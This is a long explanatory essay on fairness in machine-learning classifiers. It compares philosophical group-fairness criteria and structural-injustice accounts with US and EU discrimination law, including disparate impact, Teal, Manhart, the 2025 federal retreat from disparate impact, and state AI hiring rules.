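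They also give groups a modest role. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that individual or causal criteria could also detect unfair departures, but that groups make patterns easier to see in practice. Ben-David and colleagues' group scores, which start from evidence about mistreated individuals, follow that suggestion.

### Four choices behind a group criterion

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* applies theories of justice to groups directly. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes a version of the same framework. It defines group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups, which requires four choices:

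- Utility: how much each combination of decision and true outcome benefits or harms a person.
- Relevant groups: whose average utility one compares.
- Claims: which features, if any, give some people a stronger claim to utility than others.
- Pattern: equality, sufficiency, priority or maximin.

With U for utility and J for the feature that gives people their claims, the equality version is

E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

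where E stands for the average. The familiar criteria follow from particular choices. Equal opportunity assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay have a relevant claim to one. Predictive parity, as in Heidari and colleagues' derivation, requires measuring applicants' benefit by whether they repay.

The paper illustrates the framework with a new cancer drug. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses nothing if the drug causes no side effects and 0.8 years if it does. If a patient has probability p of avoiding side effects, the expected loss from treatment is 0.8(1 − p), which is less than 0.4 when p exceeds 0.5. The hospital treats exactly these patients. Researchers tested the drug on an unrepresentative sample, and minority patients are more likely to have side effects,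 so fewer of them get the drug.

Statistical parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with p = 0.3 who now got the drug would expect to lose 0.56 years instead of 0.4. A majority patient with p = 0.8 who no longer got it would expect to lose 0.4 years instead of 0.16. Applying maximin to the patients' actual benefit avoids both harms. But it takes the drug as given, and the obvious complaint of minority patients is that researchers developed a drug that works less well for them. The hospital could make the best possible decision for every patient without addressing that complaint.

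The framework improves on the deviation account by limiting which groups count. Group membership must have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome, so a coincidental gap between people with different surnames would not matter. The criterion can't establish that influence, because it would give the same result whether membership caused the gap or was only correlated with it. Someone has to investigate the cause separately, as Lyon also requires.

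The framework's version of sufficiency requires each group's average utility to reach a threshold, the same rule that the starving group satisfied. A user can repair this by setting utility to 1 for anyone who has enough and 0 for everyone else, since the average is then the share with enough. This flexibility is useful, but it also allows very different verdicts on the same decisions. Users have to state their assumptions, but the framework doesn't determine which ones they should accept. The paper admits that the framework has no place for theories like Nozick's, in which justice depends on how people came to have what they have. Young's theory also depends on a version of that history, so much of it is missing too.

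### Measuring neighbourhoods and institutions

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to measure the causes themselves. They use "structural injustice" for circumstances in which social practices, social structures or the environment compound earlier injustice, whereas Young's definition doesn't require earlier injustice.

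Tang and colleagues define a social determinant by three conditions. It describes a context that people share, such as a neighbourhood or a jurisdiction, rather than a person. It varies between contexts largely because of social forces such as investment or policy. And if it is an average over people, nobody drew the boundaries of the context according to the trait being averaged. School funding in a zip code area qualifies, but an applicant's race doesn't, because it describes a person. The zip code doesn't qualify either, because it is only a label; they write that "one cannot improve a zip code", though one can improve the schools or the air there.

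In redlining, US officials in the twentieth century drew maps that graded neighbourhoods for lending partly by the race of their residents. Under the condition about boundaries, the racial composition of a redlined district is therefore only a proxy for race, while that of a zip code area counts as a social determinant. Boundaries with mixed origins, such as those of a school district that officials have redrawn several times, will be harder to classify.

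Tang and colleagues suggest a criterion called social determinant parity, which would compare outcomes between places with different conditions. A lender might find that it approves 60% of applicants from areas with well-funded schools and 30% of those from areas with poorly funded ones. Researchers could rarely make this comparison with the standard datasets. The Adult data contain no addresses, and researchers have dropped the location information from the communities and crime data.

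Their theoretical argument for looking at places concerns racial quotas in college admissions. They assume that minority applicants live disproportionately in a poor region, and that applicants from the same region are equally well prepared whatever their race. Suppose there are 100 minority applicants, 80 of them from the poor region, and 300 majority applicants, 120 of them from the poor region. A selective college has 80 seats. The minority's proportional share would be 20, but the college reserves 30 for them, so it admits 30% of minority applicants and about 17% of majority applicants. Suppose also that it applies these rates in both regions, and that scores are spread evenly over a 100-point range in each region, starting at 0 in the poor region and somewhat higher in the rich one.

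| Rich region's lead | Cut-off for minority applicants from the rich region | Cut-off for majority applicants from the poor region |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 83 |
| 5 points | 75 | 83 |

When the gap between the regions is large, the richer applicants still need the higher score, but when it is smaller, majority applicants from the poor region need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich one. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this result and call it a paradox because the quota is more likely to create a new disadvantage as the old injustice declines.

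The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the quota stays the same while the disadvantage it is meant to correct shrinks. A college could reduce the quota as the regions converge. The reversal also requires separate cut-offs for each region. If the college had one cut-off for each racial group, majority applicants from the poor region would face the higher cut-off however much the regions differed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out discrimination within a region, so it can't represent a black student whose teachers in a rich suburb expect little of her. The model does show that race alone is a crude guide to who has had fewer opportunities.

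The evidence from real data is mixed. In the 2023 US census data for California, black women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Comparing races and sexes would not reveal these differences. But the deprivation index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so incomes should be lower in the areas it ranks as deprived. People with low incomes may also move to cheaper areas. The figures therefore don't show how much living in a deprived area reduces a woman's income.

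Tang and colleagues examined a second, more informative dataset of about 54,000 breast screening records from one American healthcare system. On average, white women in deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than those in affluent areas, although the system used the same guideline everywhere. Tang and colleagues suggest that transport and access to care may explain the delay, but they don't claim to have shown this. They also simulated giving 10,000 women in the poor region their first screening at the ages typical of the affluent one, and early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461. The simulation counts a detection as early if the first screening comes no later than the cancer, so screening women sooner was almost bound to raise the number.

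Social determinant parity is formally the same as ordinary statistical parity, with areas in place of races, and it has the same weaknesses. A lender could satisfy it by refusing more people from areas with good schools. Tang and colleagues reply that it has a different purpose, which is to find conditions that someone could change, and they think such an audit should come before any attempt to adjust a classifier. They give a similar answer to the objection that causal models of race already include the effects of neighbourhoods. Such a model may estimate how a prediction would change if a person's race were different, but that isn't an estimate of what would happen if the city funded the person's school properly.

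This brings the proposal closer to Young's account than the previous two. Sandy's problem had much to do with the distance between her job and the apartments she could afford, and nothing to do with her race. But a comparison between areas can detect only conditions that differ between them. If every landlord in Sandy's city asks for a deposit of three months' rent, deposits will not explain any difference between its neighbourhoods, even if they make many people homeless. An investigator would need data from cities with different deposit requirements to detect that effect.

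Ferrara uses "structural" more loosely, for any setting in which relations between people or things affect outcomes. In one example, a route-recommendation app keeps traffic flowing but steers pedestrians away from one neighbourhood's shops. The app may treat all its users alike, so a criterion that compares them will miss the harm to the shopkeepers. Not every such effect is an injustice, since any route favours some shops over others. But the example shows that an audit can fail by comparing the wrong people, even if it measures the right thing about them.

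### Equal predictive values and a separate question of burdens

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, wants to keep structural injustice out of the test for a fair procedure. He argues that a scoring procedure doesn't discriminate if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups. He treats whether the burdens it imposes are just as a separate question, which depends on the wider distribution of benefits and burdens in society.

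This would settle the COMPAS dispute in Northpointe's favour. Hinsch argues that error rates are a poor measure of someone's risk of being misjudged. The false positive rate is calculated among people who don't have the predicted trait, and a decision-maker who knew who they were would not need a prediction. The decision-maker does know how it has classified each person, and Hinsch appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that a probability estimate should use all the available evidence. So the relevant figure is the share of people with that classification who are misclassified.

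Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. From the passenger's point of view, the false positive rate is the right figure. But security staff can't verify what the passenger knows, and Hinsch denies that people must always act on what others know about themselves. He adds that such cases are unusual, since loan applicants are often no more certain than the bank about whether they will repay.

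A defender of equal error rates could reply that the issue is fairness between people, not the best estimate of a risk. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (Cangiotti and Loi, 2022) cites an argument with the premise that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants facing similar charges. In an example from the paper, 6,000 men and 4,000 women are on trial, of whom 2,000 men and 500 women are guilty. The court convicts three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent in both sexes. Innocent men and innocent women therefore face the same risk of conviction, but 21% of the convicted men are innocent, compared with 48% of the convicted women, because a smaller share of the women on trial are guilty.

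Hinsch would call this procedure unfair to women. In a 2023 article, he treated error rates as the right index of fairness, which he now considers a mistake. He also has a practical reason for wanting a single criterion. If regulators accept either measure, companies can engage in "fairness shopping" by choosing whichever suits their business.

On his criterion, group A has the procedural complaint in the loan example, although its members get twice as many loans. The burden is a refusal, and 15% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 4.3% in group B. Hinsch can accept this result, since he thinks that fair procedures and just outcomes are logically independent. Hedden's coin example is a harder case for him. The algorithm used each coin's true chance of landing heads, but its predictions of heads were less reliable in room B. Hinsch calls equal predictive values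 an "indisputable" requirement, yet the people in room B have no obvious complaint. He could require only calibration instead, which the coin algorithm satisfies, but a calibrated score doesn't guarantee that yes-or-no decisions are equally reliable in every group.

Hinsch addresses structural injustice by requiring that the burdens on individuals be proportionate, and he thinks an average is not enough to judge this. A low credit rating based on frequent moves may be accurate, but it does more harm to someone with a low income than to a well-paid professional. Tenants like Sandy, who move because landlords sell their buildings, would bear the heavier burden. Hinsch also requires that the burdens on the most disadvantaged people be reasonable. He holds that philosophy can't determine the maximum burden, so a fair political process has to set it.

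Hinsch also requires that the burdens fit a just overall distribution. In his view, inequalities between groups are unjust when they persist and concern important goods such as income or social positions, a test close to Young's. He nevertheless rejects the idea of group fairness, arguing that it would be puzzling to say a group has been treated unfairly if every individual in it has been treated fairly.

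This objection works against a criterion for procedures, but it doesn't rule out comparing groups. Hinsch says people have a claim that their groups should have a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests, and he thinks this claim supports proportional representation in positions such as senior management. He therefore treats the comparison between groups as a matter of distributive justice rather than procedural fairness, but he offers no formula for it there.

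### Why merit does not pick out the groups

All four proposals compare groups of some kind. One could try to derive the groups from a theory of justice, but Cangiotti and Loi prove that hardly any procedure could meet the resulting standard. A theory of justice specifies what justifies treating people differently, such as guilt in a criminal trial, and every other trait is then morally arbitrary. A fair procedure would give equally deserving people the same chances whatever their arbitrary traits.

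They suppose that a court's procedure is deterministic, so that some set of facts X settles whether it acquits a defendant. X may include the evidence, the defendant's tone of voice and whether the judge is hungry. If the procedure is imperfect, X doesn't match innocence exactly. Suppose X is present for some innocent defendants and absent for others. Defendants with X and defendants without it are then two groups separated by something other than innocence, so the distinction counts as arbitrary. Innocent people are certain to be acquitted if they are in the first group and convicted if they are in the second. If the procedure makes mistakes only about guilty defendants, the same argument applies to them.

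In the loan example, X is whatever makes the lender approve an application. It is present for 81 of the 90 applicants who would repay and absent for the other 9, who therefore have no chance of a loan. The only procedures that avoid this are perfect ones, ones that treat everyone the same, and some lotteries. Those lotteries have to ignore a lot of information. If a lender approved applicants with a probability equal to their score, repayers who scored 0.9 would have a better chance than repayers who scored 0.6, although the score is not what makes them deserve the loan.

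The natural objection is that X is not arbitrary, because good evidence of innocence is a reason to acquit. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex might also correlate with innocence, and most people would still think it unfair for a court to decide by sex. Anyone who accepts the use of evidence but rejects the use of sex must explain the difference, and can't do so by saying that sex isn't merit, because evidence isn't merit either.

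Kearns and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by testing only subgroups that simple rules can define. The problem is pressing for the deviation account because, without some limit on the groups, every deterministic procedure that wrongs one of several equally deserving people would commit a structural injustice. The causal condition in the four-choice framework helps but is not enough on its own, because a judge's hunger also causes convictions, and nobody thinks that defendants heard before lunch are a group with a claim to parity.

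Cangiotti and Loi prove that one can't derive a workable group criterion from a theory that only specifies what each person deserves. This is a weaker conclusion than their paper's title suggests, because a theory may specify more than that. Rawls also identifies social positions, and Young describes which relations between groups amount to oppression. In their summary of the paper, Cangiotti and Loi consider giving up group fairness but prefer to look for a better account of what makes some groups morally arbitrary.

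### Causes outside the decision

Even a criterion that compared the right groups would usually cover only one decision. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and argues that it leaves out both the causes of differences between groups and the consequences of the decisions. He considers a court with a perfect risk assessment. The assessment would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but with the base rates in ProPublica's data, it would still label 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants as future reoffenders. Green attributes such differences in part to past and present discrimination, which has left black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime. A court that jailed everyone the tool flagged would punish black defendants for the effects of that discrimination.

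Green recommends two kinds of reform, drawn from the work of Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. The relational response reduces the differences between groups before the decision, for example through better schools and affordable housing. The structural response lowers the stakes of the decision. In college admissions, that would mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. In criminal justice, it would mean jailing fewer people before trial and offering high-risk defendants support instead. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending.

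Algorithms can contribute to such reforms. Several US states use them to clear criminal records faster. Baumann describes a system, built with the human services department of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, that helps direct rental assistance to people through active outreach. A prediction that someone may lose their home then leads to help, whereas a lender might refuse them a loan because of the same prediction.

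The impossibility results still apply to this approach, though Green describes it as an escape from them. If a high-risk label brings support instead of jail, mistakes will still fall unequally on groups with different base rates, but they will do less damage, and the people with the obvious complaint will be those wrongly labeled low-risk. Reducing the differences in base rates would remove the conflict, but it could take decades, and judges have to decide cases now. Green accepts that reform will be gradual and keeps formal criteria for cases where neither the differences between groups nor the effects of the decisions involve a social hierarchy. This leaves open which criterion a judge should prefer in the meantime when there is such a hierarchy.

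Green offers questions instead of a formula because he thinks a mathematical model of substantive equality would narrow and distort it. The questions are whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse, and which reforms would reduce it. He concedes that people will disagree about the answers, and that defenders of formal criteria tend to answer no to the first two questions even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say. A developer who hoped for a test to run before releasing a model will find this unsatisfying. A lender that took the questions seriously might conclude that the main remedies were beyond its power. It could change its terms or stop penalising people for frequent moves, but only a government could fund the schools or change the law on deposits.

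## Persons and groups in discrimination law

An applicant from group B may know only that the lender refused her and that it approves 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. Whether those rates give her a legal claim depends on which kind of discrimination the law forbids.

### Treatment, impact and indirect discrimination

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Cox (1988), in *The Supreme Court, Title VII and "Voluntary" Affirmative Action*, describes a counterfactual test, under which an employer may not treat a person differently than it would have "but for" that person's race or sex. The employer may otherwise use any criterion, even an unreasonable one.

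Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention a protected attribute excludes many more members of one group than of another, and the decision-maker can't justify the rule. The US Supreme Court recognised such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). In 1991 Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A worker first shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

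If the lender's figures described an employer choosing among 200 job applicants, group B's selection rate would be half of group A's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, so the worker would easily pass the first step. The employer would answer that 90% of the people it selected in each group turned out well.

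The European counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The directive also covers goods and services, including loans.

The person who complains need not belong to the disadvantaged group. In the CHEZ case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

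Cox thinks that disparate treatment and disparate impact express incompatible ideas of equality, the first about individuals and the second about groups, and that enforcing both has made Title VII incoherent.

### Fiss and Brest on equal protection

The same dispute arises in constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that courts had wrongly read this clause as only a ban on discriminating. He thought it should prohibit whatever aggravates or perpetuates "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group" (quoted in Driver 2024, *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*). Fiss reserved this protection for social groups that had long been at the bottom of society and had little political power. Black Americans were his main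 example.

Fiss returned to the dispute in an encyclopedia entry, *Racial Discrimination*, and illustrated it with an employment test. An employer might falsify a black applicant's score. It might score the test honestly but choose a difficult verbal test for manual work because it expects the test to screen out more black applicants than white ones. Or the job might really need verbal skills, and the test might still screen out more black applicants. A principle concerned only with how people are selected prohibits the first two practices and allows the third. If the principle instead concerns the status of black Americans, it counts against the third practice too, and allows it only when the employer's reason is exceptionally strong. Fiss admits that this is a real sacrifice, because the employer's purpose is legitimate.

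Critics object that the amendment protects persons. Fiss's entry gives the other side's reply, that a person's status depends largely on the status of the group others identify them with. Fiss adds that a court can order an employer to stop using a test without finding the employer at fault, since the order only requires the employer to act justly from then on.

Brest's *In Defense of the Antidiscrimination Principle* (1976) argued for the principle that Fiss wanted to replace, which creates a strong presumption against decisions that would have been different but for someone's race. Brest's reasons go beyond fairness in selection. Such decisions often reflect a failure to care about members of another race as much as one's own, and their effects add up when the same person faces them at school, at work and at the bank. Brest accepted that courts sometimes have to look at a rule's effects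 on a group, or order a remedy that benefits one, but for him the purpose was always justice for the group's members.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Brest could object to many of the rules that Fiss wanted to strike down. They differ over rules that harm a disadvantaged group but do not involve or result from past or present discrimination. Brest's principle gives no grounds for objecting to such rules. To object to a classifier's refusals, Brest would need to know how group B's members came to have low scores, while Fiss would need only a prediction of how the refusals will affect the group.

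In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court considered a verbal test that black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that a disparate impact doesn't violate the Constitution unless the government intended to discriminate. According to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, courts consequently stopped correcting the self-reinforcing effects of earlier discrimination unless a statute or regulation required them to. Under Davis, a gap between groups in a public agency's classifier is at most evidence of intent in a constitutional case.

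Young, in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, agrees with Fiss that equal protection is about status, and that treating people in unequal positions alike can reinforce their inequality. But she finds his concept of a social group too "naturalistic and reifying", meaning that it treats groups as if they existed in nature. This fits her own later view of groups as positions in social relations. How a court defines groups also affects who gets protection, since a judge who looks for natural groups may overlook people whom institutions have only recently begun to treat as a group.

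Driver raises a different problem: people disagree about what lowers a group's status. Fiss doubted that anyone believed preferential admissions to law schools did so. But Justice William O. Douglas had already written that such policies placed "a stamp of inferiority" on minority students, and Derrick Bell, a leading civil rights scholar, made a similar point in 1979. Driver also finds arguments of this form in Plessy v. Ferguson, the 1896 decision that upheld segregation. A principle isn't refuted because judges have misused it, but a court applying Fiss's principle would need evidence about status, which approval rates alone don't provide.

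### Manhart and the accurate average

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid its retired employees a monthly pension for life. Because women live longer on average, it required each woman to contribute 14.84% more than a man with the same salary, though both could expect the same pension. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court held that requiring larger contributions from women violated Title VII.

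Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court objected that many women don't live as long as the average man, and that these women had paid more without getting a longer pension. The department replied that with equal contributions men would subsidise women. The Court answered that insurance always involves subsidies of this kind, as when healthy people help pay for the care of the sick.

In his case of the unlabelled coins, Hedden would let an algorithm use people's rooms to score them so that it stays calibrated. The Court rejected using sex in this way. The EU's Court of Justice did the same in Test-Achats (2011), which ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. A model can therefore be unlawful because it uses sex, even if using sex makes it more accurate.

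Cox treats Manhart as the clearest example of the individualist approach, but also notices a gap in its usual justification. If the wrong is judging someone by an average that may not fit them, it is hard to see why employers may judge people by diplomas or test scores, which are imperfect averages too. Something about sex and race has to explain the difference. So even the rule that most firmly protects persons depends on a list of attributes, and the obvious reasons for listing them concern how societies have treated the groups they define.

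### Teal and the favourable total

In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors and eliminated candidates who failed. Among those who passed, it promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white candidates.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
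| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Four black employees who had failed the test sued. The state argued that there was no disparate impact because the overall promotion results favoured black candidates. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other black candidates did nothing for those whom the test had kept out.

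Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the majority had confused two kinds of claim. The four employees could challenge the test only because black candidates as a group had done worse on it. He argued that, having relied on the group's test results to bring the claim, they shouldn't be able to ignore the group's results at the end of the selection process.

Treating the pass rates as evidence answers part of this. They give a court reason to ask whether the test measures anything the job requires, and if it doesn't, each person it excluded has a complaint. But the 53 white candidates who failed the same test had no such claim, even though they would have suffered the same wrong if the wrong were simply losing a promotion to a useless test. The four employees' complaint was therefore both personal and about their group.

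Under Teal, an employer that uses a classifier to screen applications before a manager decides can't defend a large gap between groups at the screening step by showing that its final hires satisfy statistical parity. The 1991 law lets a worker challenge the whole process as one practice when its parts can't be separated for analysis. This may be the only option with a model that combines hundreds of features.

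### Moreau on personal and group wrongs

The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks that courts and scholars keep disagreeing about whether discrimination wrongs persons or groups because both answers are sometimes right. *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*, describes three ways in which discrimination can fail to treat people as equals. It can subordinate them to others, deny them deliberative freedom (roughly, the freedom to make choices without always having to think about their race or sex or be burdened by it), or leave them without a basic good that they need to be equals in their society.

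Moreau then distinguishes personal wrongs from group wrongs by their remedies. A personal wrong gives a particular person a claim to something, such as a job or an apology, while a group wrong gives members of the group a claim only to a change in the practice. In one of her examples, rules barred women with naturally high levels of certain hormones from women's races unless they took medication. The excluded athletes suffered a personal wrong and had a claim to run. Moreau holds that the rules also helped to subordinate women from the Global South generally, most of whom will never enter a race. Those women have a claim only to see the rules changed.

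A group wrong in this sense consists entirely in wrongs to the group's members. That makes Moreau's view compatible with normative individualism, but it also raises the question of why someone who has suffered a wrong should have no claim of her own. The most plausible answer is that she does have a claim, shared with everyone else in the group, to have the practice changed.

Some scholars treat direct discrimination (the European term for disparate treatment) as a wrong to persons and indirect discrimination as a wrong to groups. Moreau rejects this view, and Teal supports her, since the four employees in that case used group rates to claim promotions for themselves. In the loan example, a refused applicant from group B who would have repaid might ask for her loan, while other members of the group could ask only for a better model.

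### Less discriminatory models

The last step of a disparate impact case, the search for a "less discriminatory alternative", suits classifiers well because developers can often build many models that perform about equally. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this search as a guiding principle, under which one should choose the algorithm with the least disparate impact among those that are equally effective.

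Suppose the lender's developers add applicants' records of paying rent and obtain a second model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A, would repay; would default | 54; 6 | 52; 4 |
| Approved in group B, would repay; would default | 27; 3 | 29; 5 |
| Approval rates, groups A and B | 60%; 30% | 56%; 34% |
| Approved applicants who repay, both groups | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |

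The lender makes as many good loans and as many bad ones as before, and the gap in approval rates falls from 30 points to 22, so the second model is less discriminatory on the usual legal comparison. But it fails equal opportunity and predictive parity, both of which the first model satisfied. It approves 87% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 97% of those in group B, and approved applicants repay 93% of the time in group A and 85% in group B. The legal search for a less discriminatory alternative thus tends to favour the fairness criterion closest to statistical parity, though no one has argued for choosing it over the others.

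How the developers reached the second model also matters. If they had lowered the cut-off for group B, they would have treated applicants differently because of their group. The 1991 law explicitly forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. The developers instead added rent records, a change that applies the same rule to everyone. But if they chose those records because the records helped group B, someone in group A who lost a loan might say that her group was the reason.

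The nearest precedent is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because almost no black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before using any of them looks more like an employer designing a test, and runs less legal risk than one who replaces a model after applicants have seen their results.

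### Harvard and Ames

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The majority wrote that "[e]liminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, as long as it judges her as an individual. Driver thinks both sides appealed to the harm of subordination. For example, the organisation that sued argued that Harvard demeaned Asian American applicants by giving them low personal ratings. In *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, Siegel (2011) found a third concern, social division, which led earlier swing Justices to uphold race-conscious remedies in some cases and restrict them in others.

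For classifiers, the decision mainly restricts remedies. A public university could hardly defend a model that added 100 points to every black applicant's score to correct for average disadvantage, as Binns's imagined college does for group A. But it could still consider the hardships each applicant had faced. The decision didn't abolish disparate impact claims or settle whether choosing a race-blind model partly for its racial effects counts as discrimination.

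In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, brought a disparate treatment claim, alleging that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Lower courts had required her, as a member of a majority group, to show "background circumstances" suggesting that this employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". If an employer adjusts a classifier's scores to help group B, a rejected applicant from group A who brings such a claim now faces the same standard of proof as anyone else. The ruling did not change the law on claims based on group rates.

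### Federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible. It required federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review the rules that allow them. A president can't repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each kind of claim depends on whether the claim is based on a statute or an agency rule.

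Job applicants rely on Title VII itself. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under that law, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers could still sue, but the agency would not obtain the employer's data for them. In one such suit, which concerns a classifier, Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software led employers to reject him for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal court in California let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

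Disparate impact complaints against organisations that receive federal money have a less secure legal basis. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids these organisations from discriminating intentionally, and only agency regulations extended the ban to disparate impact. Since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), private citizens have been unable to sue under those regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate impact provisions from its own regulations. If a police force or court that it funds uses a risk tool with unequal error rates, people can no longer base a complaint to the department on those rates alone, and the department doesn't have to consider whether a better tool was available.

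In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact. The applicant in group B would then need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her group, and the existence of the second model would not help her. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to remove its own disparate impact rule. Removing that rule would matter less, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims.

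### State and European law

Several states have moved the other way. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's ban on job discrimination to automated decision systems, and treat whether an employer tested for bias as relevant evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year and to publish selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. Employers don't have to reach any particular rate, but rejected applicants can see the figures they would need for a disparate impact claim.

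State officials can also act against lenders. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. Such a model could lower the score of an applicant with a perfect credit record because other people who attended the same college had defaulted.

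EU law gives people some rights that don't depend on how anyone else is treated. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions made solely by automated means and, where it permits them, generally entitles people to human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. These rights help someone challenge an error in her own file, but not a gap between groups. The AI Act comes closer to addressing such gaps, because it requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

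Someone who alleges indirect discrimination still has to find evidence. Ben-David and colleagues assume in their evidence sets that a refused applicant can see how the lender treated someone similar. But a German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, for a job that matched her qualifications and wouldn't tell her whom it had hired. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.
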